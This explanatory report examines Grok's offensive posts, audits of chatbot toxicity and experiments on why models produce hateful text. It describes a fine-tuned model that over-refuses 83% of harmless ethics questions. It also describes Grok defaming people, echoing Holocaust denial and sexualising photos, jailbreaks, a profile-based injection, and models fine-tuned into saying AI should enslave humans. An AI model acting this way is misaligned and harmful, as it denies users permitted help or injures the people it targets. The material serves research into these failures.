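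On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so keen to please that people could manipulate it. Three days later, xAI gave a technical account that traced this compliance to instructions someone at the company had written. The two explanations are compatible, because a chatbot instructed to mirror people will be easy to manipulate. But Musk's emphasised what users did and treated compliance as a trait of Grok rather than a result of the company's instructions.

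Users provoked some of Grok's offensive replies. NPR described neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into "recommending a second Holocaust", and the question about a 20th-century figure was a leading one. But Engadget noted that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. The historian Angus Johnston called both explanations "easily falsified", because in one widely shared thread Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself and continued when users objected.

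The timing also complicates xAI's account. TechCrunch reported on 6 July that Grok was blaming "Jewish executives" for the politics of Hollywood films, a day before the update that xAI says caused the trouble. This suggests that something else was already pushing Grok in the same direction, and the previous weekend's instructions are an obvious candidate. A single early reply does not refute xAI's explanation for the flood of offensive replies on 8 July, however, and the ablations are good evidence that the three lines mattered.

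According to The Decoder, xAI called the episode an isolated incident and blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. The ablations can show that Grok behaved better without certain lines in the prompt, but they cannot establish that the prompt alone was at fault, because the same lines might not have led another model to praise Hitler. A model with different training might have matched the tone of a hostile thread by being sarcastic. Mahadevan told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond", but the sentence's effect also depends on what the model has already learned.

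Outsiders could not check the central claim either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending the politically correct and did not find it. xAI may not have invented the line, since it said that the line came from separate code, but the prompts on GitHub were not a complete record of what the model received. Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

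Neither explanation covered testing. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues asked xAI whether it tests updates for antisemitism before release and whether it had seen warning signs before the May and July incidents. The answers would matter more than which lines were faulty, because a company that tested the update and missed the problem needs better tests, while one that had no test for changes outside the model needs a different release process.

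### Abuse of Polish and Turkish politicians

During the same hours, Grok also abused politicians in other languages. In Polish, it called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor who had sold Poland to Germany and the European Union, made crude sexual insults about him and his wife, and attacked politicians from the rival Law and Justice party. In Turkish, it insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Poland said it would complain to the European Commission, and a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content.

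The Polish posts fit xAI's account fairly well. A prompt to reflect a post's language and tone would make Grok reply in Polish, and swear, when a Polish user swore. Grok also insulted whichever side the user disliked. When The Guardian asked Grok about Tusk, it replied that "truth takes priority over politeness", which nearly paraphrases the instruction to tell it like it is.

A narrow repair could also miss posts like these. Abuse of a prime minister is not hate speech under the UN's working definition, so a filter built only to block hate speech could let it through. A filter that worked well only in English might miss these posts because they were in another language.

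### False claims in September and November 2025

After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok named an innocent Canadian man as the killer. It was repeating a claim from an X account that impersonated a television station. The man deleted his own account after people harassed him. Users did not have to provoke Grok to get this reply, which was polite and sounded factual but did him more harm than most insults would have.

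In November Grok replied in French to a post by a convicted Holocaust denier. The reply claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were used to disinfect against typhus, not to kill people. Two days later it was still online and had about a million views. Grok's account then posted corrections, and prosecutors in Paris added the post to an existing investigation of X.

As in July, Grok answered an extremist's post with an extremist reply. xAI said in July that it had removed the code that made Grok mirror such posts, but it published no comparable account of the French reply. The old fault may have survived in another form, or a Holocaust denier's thread may be enough to sway the model without any instruction to mirror it, since language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. In either case, the screening xAI had promised should have caught the reply, unless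 it was weaker in French.

The same week, Grok began to praise Musk absurdly, for example by ranking him above professional athletes for fitness. Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, much the same explanation he had given in July.

### Sexualised images of real people

xAI had let users edit uploaded photos since March 2025. In July 2025 it released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for nudity and sexual content. Its safeguards against fake nudes of real people failed almost immediately.

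In December 2025, users began replying to other people's photos in public threads and asking Grok to show the person in underwear or a bikini. Grok posted the resulting images where the person and their followers could see them. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Outside researchers later tried to estimate the number of images.

Users chose the targets and made the requests, so they played a larger part here than in any of the earlier episodes. Yet they often needed no tricks, because Grok did what they asked in plain words. Musk also publicized the trend with a joke at his own expense, which harmed nobody but showed a very large audience what the tool would do. Masnick and Bode, in *Grok stories*, describe how he had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect". After reporters pointed out that people were doing the same to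 children, he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences".

On 9 January 2026, AP News (2026) reported that Grok had restricted image generation after a global backlash. At first, only paying subscribers could use the feature on X, so fewer people could edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but subscribers still could. Several days later, X said it would stop Grok's account on the platform from making these edits for any user. The second measure addressed the problem itself, and xAI could have built it in before release.

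### Racist posts and copied profiles in 2026

In March 2026 X began investigating "hate-filled, racist posts" that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to a Sky News reporter's video cited in Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and X and xAI did not respond to its questions. The posts appear to belong with the vulgar ones about religious groups and football disasters described earlier. Users had provoked Grok by asking for vulgarity, but Grok published the results publicly on X.

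On Tuesday 11 August Grok posted a baseless claim that Musk watches child sexual abuse material, and a call to assassinate him. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026), users had put the words in their own profiles and then asked Grok to repeat what was there.

Asked about it afterwards, Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection usually means that outside text, such as a web page, contains a command that the model follows against the user's wishes. Here the users got what they wanted, so the label fits poorly. The explanation also came from the chatbot, not from xAI's engineers. Musk had dismissed an earlier explanation from Grok in August 2025, when it gave made-up reasons for a brief suspension of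 its account, saying "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

Users had dictated sentences for Tay to repeat in 2016. The only real difference ten years later was that users stored the sentence in a profile. A filter that checked only the request would not have flagged it. One that checked the finished reply should have caught it easily, since a call to kill a named person is recognisable without context. Either xAI's screening did not cover threats and false accusations, or it missed a very plain example.

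### Choices and provocation

The operator updated Grok's instructions at 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, and the output changed within hours. The update explains the timing much better than the users do, because people who enjoy making chatbots say vile things were on X before then and are still there, and their number did not jump that night. Users had more to do with what followed. Once the first posts spread, people arrived to see what else they could get Grok to say, and some of the worst replies answered leading questions.

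xAI's repairs point the same way. It rewrote prompts, removed code, froze the account and restricted image editing, and all of these were under its control throughout. That does not prove that anyone wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The return of the old lines looks like an accident. The decision to make Grok less "politically correct" was deliberate, and so was the decision to let it post publicly without a person checking each reply. Both made accidents more likely and more visible, and the list of Grok's failures would be shorter if it had only ever talked to one user at a time.

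Whether xAI knew of the risks in advance is now a matter for the courts. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI and X, over the images (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). Their central allegation is that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit that also names Musk and alleges that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. If the cases make internal messages public, they could show what xAI's staff saw before a release, which the company's public explanations have left out.

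## Audits of public chatbots

The lawsuits may reveal what xAI's staff knew about Grok. Until then, outsiders can learn how a chatbot behaves only by testing it or counting what it publishes, and small choices in a study's design can greatly change the results.

### How auditors build a test

Auditors first write prompts. They can ask a chatbot how far it agrees with a bigoted statement, ask it an open question, or give it a bigoted document to summarise. A chatbot may do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

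Auditors also decide how often to repeat each prompt. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. If a chatbot gives an offensive reply one time in twenty, someone who asks ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

Auditors have to grade a chatbot's replies, with a pass or fail, a score or a written comparison. Human graders are slow and disagree with one another. A language model can grade thousands of replies quickly but makes mistakes.

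Auditors also need to record the date, the account settings and the exact version of the model. "Grok" is the name of a series of models, and if a chatbot's memory is turned on, an auditor's earlier questions may change its later answers.

### The Anti-Defamation League's scores

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation founded to fight antisemitism, has run several audits. For *Generating Hate*, published in March 2025, it gave four models statements about Jews and Israel and asked them to rate how strongly they agreed. It sent each model 8,600 queries, 34,400 in all. Answers like these are easy to grade, but few people ask chatbots to rate statements.

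The OECD's incident monitor lists the audit as an AI incident under the title *ADL Uncovers Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias in Major AI Models* (2025). An audit can therefore raise the incident count even if no member of the public has received an offensive reply.

The ADL's next and broader comparison, announced in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), was an index based on more than 25,000 chats it held between August and October 2025. The prompts covered anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas, divided into 37 subcategories. They came in five formats: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. Both people and AI graded the replies.

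Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 points out of 100. Grok came last with 21, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford*. Grok scored perfectly on the survey questions about anti-Jewish bias and almost perfectly on those about anti-Zionist bias, but it scored zero on 5 of the 15 tests. An audit that only asked models to rate statements, as the ADL's had done a year earlier, would probably have put Grok near the top.

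The ADL gave credit for recognising a harmful theory and arguing against it, so a neutral summary of a hateful document could lose points without adding anything hateful. Grok's score of 21 therefore does not mean that 79% of its replies were antisemitic. A bare summary is similar to the translations that OpenAI's rules allow, so a model could follow its developer's rules and still score badly. In a clearer failure, some models that were asked for a YouTube script wrote lines blaming "Jewish-controlled central banks" for every major economic collapse.

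The ADL also chose what to count as bias. Its anti-Zionist category is the most disputed, and Gizmodo's reporter pointed out that antisemitism and anti-Zionism are different. Readers who agree can look at the anti-Jewish results alone, but the headline score includes both.

The ADL's scores do not measure how often chatbots give offensive replies in ordinary use, because every chat was about antisemitism or extremism, which most people seldom discuss with a chatbot. The ADL says its prompts reflected how average users behave, not bad actors, and that may be true of the prompts' wording.

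### The same questions in Persian

In *Lost in Translation* (July 2026), the ADL found that every chatbot it tested rejected antisemitism less well in Persian than in English. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 from 9 to 30 March, during the war between the United States and Iran. They set each account not to save or use information about the user, and asked each of eight questions ten times in each language.

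Those figures give 640 replies (8 × 10 × 2 × 4), but the ADL reported 800. Ten questions instead of eight, or five models instead of four, would give 800. The ADL did not explain the difference. It probably does not affect the main finding, but it makes the audit harder to repeat.

Some questions contained a conspiracy theory. One, according to The Jerusalem Post, was whether the US was "acting as a puppet for Zionists" in attacking Iran. When the ADL asked in English whether Donald Trump was a puppet for the Jews, Grok said there was no credible evidence and called the idea an antisemitic conspiracy theory. In Persian, it said Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which concedes part of the claim.

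Another question used a Persian word that means "Jewlike" and describes bad character. Gemini called the term antisemitic in English, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. The ADL acknowledged that the word is common in everyday Persian and that its analysis applied "a Western framework". Persian speakers reviewed the prompts and findings. Even so, a chatbot that fails this test may be following normal Persian usage, which hardly justifies a slur but is a different fault from inventing one.

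The grading is the weakest part of the ADL's audit. A Gemini model translated the Persian replies into English, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20. GPT-4.1 then summarised each set of replies to suggest themes before the researchers read the set. Much of the finding was about hedging, which translation can weaken or strengthen. The ADL published examples and descriptions but no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

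Two of the audit's observations do not depend on anyone's view of antisemitism. ChatGPT supplied nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. Gemini named the war in English but in Persian described what American involvement in a future conflict might look like. Both are good evidence that Persian speakers got worse service, but weaker support for the claim by Jonathan Greenblatt, the ADL's chief executive, that the models "fueled conspiracy theories about Jews", since most of the published Persian replies were vague rather than hostile.

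### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

Auditors can also count what a chatbot has already published. After Grok began posting sexualised edits of people's photos on X, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated how many it had posted. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the calculation.

Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. Researchers took a random sample of 20,000, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. At that rate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to an estimated 23,338 across all the images posted.

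That last figure is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The figure may also be an undercount. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) explains that people checked the images the tool had flagged as likely to show a child, which would not catch any child the tool had missed.

For the 3 million, errors by the tool matter more than chance. The CCDH gave its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. This measure combines precision (P), the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall (R), the share of sexualised images that the tool flags:

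F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The true total would be about 2.7 million if the tool's only errors were false flags, and about 3.3 million if its only errors were misses. Sampling error adds only about 30,000 in either direction, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed this range.

The CCDH's count also depends on its definition, which covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual poses and fluids. This would include the picture Musk requested of himself in a bikini. The CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so it could not determine how many people had consented or were already wearing a bikini.

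In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to find sexualised images of women, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million Grok images over nine days were such images. For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics, a European research group, collected both images and requests.

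| Source | Images examined | Dates of images | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The results are closer than they look, because AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. About 43% of its images therefore showed women dressed that way, which is very near The New York Times's figure. AI Forensics also found that plain requests were enough, and that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to someone else's post. Most users were therefore unlikely to be editing pictures of themselves, although this does not show whether the person pictured consented in any single case.

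X and xAI did not respond to Conger and colleagues. The week before, X had said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk had also denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok, as Robins-Early (2026) reported in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*. His denial does not conflict with the CCDH's estimate, which counts images of children in swimsuits as sexualised.

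On 13 and 14 January, after X had restricted the feature, AI Forensics found minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images. The earlier figure of 53% was therefore out of date within two weeks. Grok's separate app, however, still produced far more explicit material, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, relayed a Canadian child-protection group's finding in September that Grok was still generating banned content.

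Audits of this kind also need access to the posts. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked the group's research into sexual images made without consent. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X for an earlier study. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The prospect of a lawsuit may still deter smaller groups.

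### What the chat logs add

Researchers need real conversations to find out what people encounter in ordinary use. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free, anonymous access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to share their chats. They then ran two moderation filters over the text, OpenAI's own and Detoxify.

At least one of the two filters flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's replies as toxic, but both flagged only 2.50%. The researchers checked examples that only one filter had caught and found that most were toxic. *ToxicChat* (2023) points out that people on social media usually state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a filter trained on social media can misclassify chats.

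"Toxic" also covers much more than offensive output. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged, but an erotic story written on request does not necessarily demean anyone.

Some users sought such replies with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues found seven popular jailbreaks that users had pasted in about 9,800 times, with success rates from 16% to 71%. Together they produced roughly 5,100 flagged replies, only about 3% of the total. Most toxic replies apparently did not need a well-known jailbreak, although a jailbreak can also affect later replies in the same chat.

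*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots made public through shared links between April 2023 and October 2025. OpenAI's filter flagged 3.2% of the replies and Detoxify flagged 1.6%. People may share a chat because the chatbot was rude, or keep it to themselves for the same reason, so the rates in private use could be higher or lower.

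The two filters ranked different chatbots as the worst. OpenAI's filter flagged Grok most often, at 6.3% of replies, compared with 3.1% for Claude. Detoxify flagged Claude most often, at 6.4%, compared with 3.7% for Grok. Claude's rates are less certain because there were only 946 Claude conversations, but that does not explain why the filters gave such different results on the same text. Detoxify also flagged users' messages far more often than chatbots' replies, while OpenAI's filter flagged replies slightly more often.

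The kind of task also affects the rate of toxic replies. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that creative writing was up to twice as likely as other tasks to produce them. Differences in what users asked for may therefore explain why OpenAI's filter flagged 5.18% of replies in WildChat, well above the figure for ShareChat. About 62% of a sample of WildChat's English conversations involved creative or other writing help, compared with about a tenth of requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in ShareChat.

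Yan and colleagues found that, on all five chatbots, conversations with more toxic messages from the user also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. They concluded that toxic users draw out toxic replies. That is likely, but a correlation over a whole conversation cannot show which side was toxic first, and a user may swear because the chatbot was insulting. A request to translate an insult also makes both sides look toxic when neither is being abusive.

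*Why So Toxic?* (2022) used a more direct method on two older chatbots. It sorted each prompt-reply pair into one of four groups, based on whether the prompt and the reply were toxic, and focused on toxic replies to harmless prompts. But its prompts came from existing datasets, not from the chatbots' own users. Meta's grading of BlenderBot 3's replies came closer to ordinary use, though that chatbot dates from 2022.

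## Experiments on why language models produce hateful and abusive text

In chat logs, rude users tend to get rude replies, but researchers can't tell from the logs whether the user's rudeness caused the chatbot's or the reverse. In experiments, they can separate causes by changing one thing about a model, such as its training text or system prompt, and trying to keep the rest the same.

### Toxic endings to harmless sentences

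In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages and cut each one in half. They had five language models without safety training each write 25 short continuations of every first half. Perspective API, Google's moderation filter, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be rude or disrespectful. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

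The five models each wrote 25 continuations per opening. At least one was toxic for 82% to 90% of toxic openings and 44% to 60% of harmless ones. The share of individual continuations that are toxic can be much lower. GPT-3, the largest model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of harmless openings. If all harmless openings were equally risky, just under 3% of its individual continuations would be toxic, and somewhat more if the risk was concentrated in certain openings.

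More than a third of the "harmless" openings came from toxic sentences. The researchers deliberately included many toxic sentences, so about 50,000 of the 100,000 were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 had a toxic first half. Some of the harmless openings broke off at an opening quotation mark or after words such as "full of". A model that predicts likely text will sometimes finish such a sentence much as its author did.

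To test whether the training text was responsible, Gehman and colleagues trained one of the models, GPT-2, on additional web documents. With non-toxic documents, the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. With toxic documents, it rose to 77%. Both versions started from the same model and differed only in the additional training text, which is good evidence that the text caused the difference. Blocking a list of slurs and swear words reduced the share only to 43%.

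### Playing a bad person

Instructions can have a large effect on a model's output even after safety training. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to make OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo speak like one of 90 personas, including dictators, journalists and "a good person". They mostly asked it to say something bad about a country, a religion, a profession or another subject. They made each request five times and kept the highest toxicity score from the Perspective API.

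The average toxicity score was 0.11 without a persona and 0.62 for "a bad person". The model answered 13% of hostile requests without a persona and 96% with this one, so the persona raised the score partly by reducing refusals. Scores also rose when the model only had to continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts, from 0.09 without a persona to 0.53 for "a nasty person". Real people's names had a weaker effect on that test, and even dictators' names averaged only 0.16.

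The researchers did not retrain the model between conditions, so the instruction must have caused the difference. An operator can therefore make a fairly polite model abusive with a sentence or two of instructions.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

Later training has reduced toxic output without eliminating it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared small open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity figure fell from 20.33% to 2.58% after harmless prompts, but only from 98.75% to 62.79% after toxic ones. The paper defines this percentage as an average score in one place and a frequency in another, so the difference between versions is more informative than the numbers themselves.

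Small models also still give toxic replies to prompts about minority groups. In a stress test reported in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four already safety-trained models gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection that focuses on such groups.

Further training can also undo some of the improvement. Many developers now turn a chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models with the chat models they came from, using 1,200 toxic openings. Training on worked examples of reasoning raised the average toxicity score from about 18 to 42 out of 100. When the system prompt prohibited toxic text, the score still rose from 13 to 41. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing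 it examples, caused a smaller rise.

One explanation is that the extra training rewards correct answers and does nothing to preserve the earlier safety training. But the training may have damaged the models more generally, since those trained on worked examples also began to refuse 83% of harmless questions about ethics, up from less than 1%.

These figures cannot be assumed to hold for the strongest commercial chatbots, which are much larger and have had more safety training. Kini and colleagues found no toxicity tests in the developers' reports on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, although both reports covered other kinds of safety. Comparisons over time will also become harder. Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will have to use another filter to score new models and rescore old ones.

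### Praise for Nazis after training on bad code

In these tests the model had usually received something unpleasant, either in its training text or in its prompt. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stranger result from February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

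The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology. Others said that AI should enslave humans, or suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Another model rated 20% of the coherent answers as misaligned, the researchers' term for malicious or harmful behavior, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

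The 20% figure covers every kind of misaligned answer, including dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues gave no separate rate for hateful answers, so the experiment shows that training on bad code can lead to them, but not how often.

Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce broad misalignment. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests made it more obedient, but not broadly malicious. In the most informative comparison, the user asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a class about security, and broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flaws in the code were identical, so the difference came from whether the examples showed an assistant helping with a lesson or quietly sabotaging someone's work.

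A second dataset contained lists of numbers instead of code. The researchers created it by telling a model to be evil and having it continue lists of numbers. They then deleted that instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the lists, which often included numbers such as 666. This also caused misaligned answers, mainly when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

The effect does not require safety training, because Betley and colleagues also produced it in a model that had been through only the general stage of training. More capable models were more susceptible, with a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

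### How researchers found a "toxic persona"

Later in 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside the model. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, begins by showing that fine-tuning on bad advice can cause the same misalignment as fine-tuning on bad code. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

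As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Single numbers in the list are often hard to interpret, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that learns to rebuild each list from a few recurring patterns. In simplified form:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a pattern, or feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current text. Most of the strengths are zero. The program had 2.1 million features to choose from, and the search for the relevant ones took four steps:

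1. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 features that had become notably more active.
2. They added each feature to the original model's activations, replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. They kept the features that produced the most malicious answers without making the model incoherent.
3. They subtracted those features in the fine-tuned models to see whether the malicious answers decreased.
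4. They read the texts that activated each remaining feature most strongly, in order to work out what it represented.

Of the ten features that passed, the one with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehavior in fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

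The second and third steps make this more than a correlation. If a feature became active only as a side effect of misbehavior, adding it to a well-behaved model should change little.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its general training text, including villains. They think fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a villain, because villains are likely to give bad advice, and the model then shows a villain's other habits too. They found some support for this in reasoning models they had rewarded for wrong answers, some of which mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

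The toxic persona feature also became active on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character, so it may have contributed to the results of Deshpande and colleagues. Nobody has checked this in the model they used.

The researchers' label "toxic persona" can suggest more than they measured. Their grader looked for malicious intent and for illegal or unethical advice, not hate speech, so they did not directly test whether the feature controls slurs or bigotry. Most of their training data was also artificial. When they trained models on wrong answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned before the training.

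### Whether the effect is robust and reversible

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment, but not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o and cites earlier experiments that found little or none in some of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate depends on the judge and on the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. It can also be hard to tell malice from a general loss of ability. Two models with the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions may behave quite differently elsewhere.

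Better general training text does not seem to prevent models from becoming misaligned when they are later fine-tuned on bad advice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that had been given different text about AI during general training. Some behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

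Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a later experiment in which harmless fine-tuning only hid the problem. The models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data, so a developer who tests a repaired model with ordinary questions could easily miss the misbehavior.

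Activation steering is also only a partial fix. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering its activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 21–24%, depending on the method.

Watching the features might give a developer some warning of misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

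For *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 24,000 toxic but persuasive replies from Reddit. In some versions, the training prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five wordings led to less harassment after training than a rival method did. This fits Betley and colleagues' comparison with the security class. The model can learn to be abusive on request if the training prompt asks for abuse, but abuse may become its default if nothing in the prompt explains it.

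### Prejudice triggered by dialect

A model can pass all of these tests and still treat people differently because of how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 models for prejudice against speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers.

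The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. The score for an adjective x is an average over the texts:

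score(x) = average of log [ p(x | dialect version) / p(x | standard version) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with the dialect. The dialect prompts never mentioned race. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the results were very different. The table lists the adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect and with African Americans.

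| Model | Asked openly about African Americans | Judging a speaker of the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trained without human feedback | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5, trained with human feedback | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

Safety training often uses human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies guide the training. This appears to have led GPT-3.5 to describe African Americans favourably without changing what the model associated with their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the people who filter training data and rate replies recognise open racism but overlook subtler forms. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice.

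The prejudice also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases if the defendant spoke African American English and 62.1% if the defendant spoke standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, and the figures come from comparing the probabilities of single words, not from replies a chatbot would give to a user.

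The latest test on the same tweets is *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), which had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three models favored standard English on nearly every trait. Showing a model both versions of a tweet together generally widened the gap, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about 52%. This matters for tasks such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

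The models' ratings differed most on how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated a tweet seemed. Some of that difference may reflect a judgment about standard grammar, but the models also rated the dialect versions as less intelligent and less polite, and grammar is a poor basis for either rating.

In the side-by-side test, naming the dialect in the prompt tended to make the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models' prejudice is less visible when race is explicit. The two results may not conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, while the new prompts named only a dialect. Training Llama to give both versions the same score reduced some gaps and widened others.

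*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a broader test of 19 models, including more recent commercial ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 new pairs of texts. On average, they called the dialect version professional 77 percentage points less often, and its writer hireable 31 points less often. The difference was in the same direction for all 19 models on both questions.

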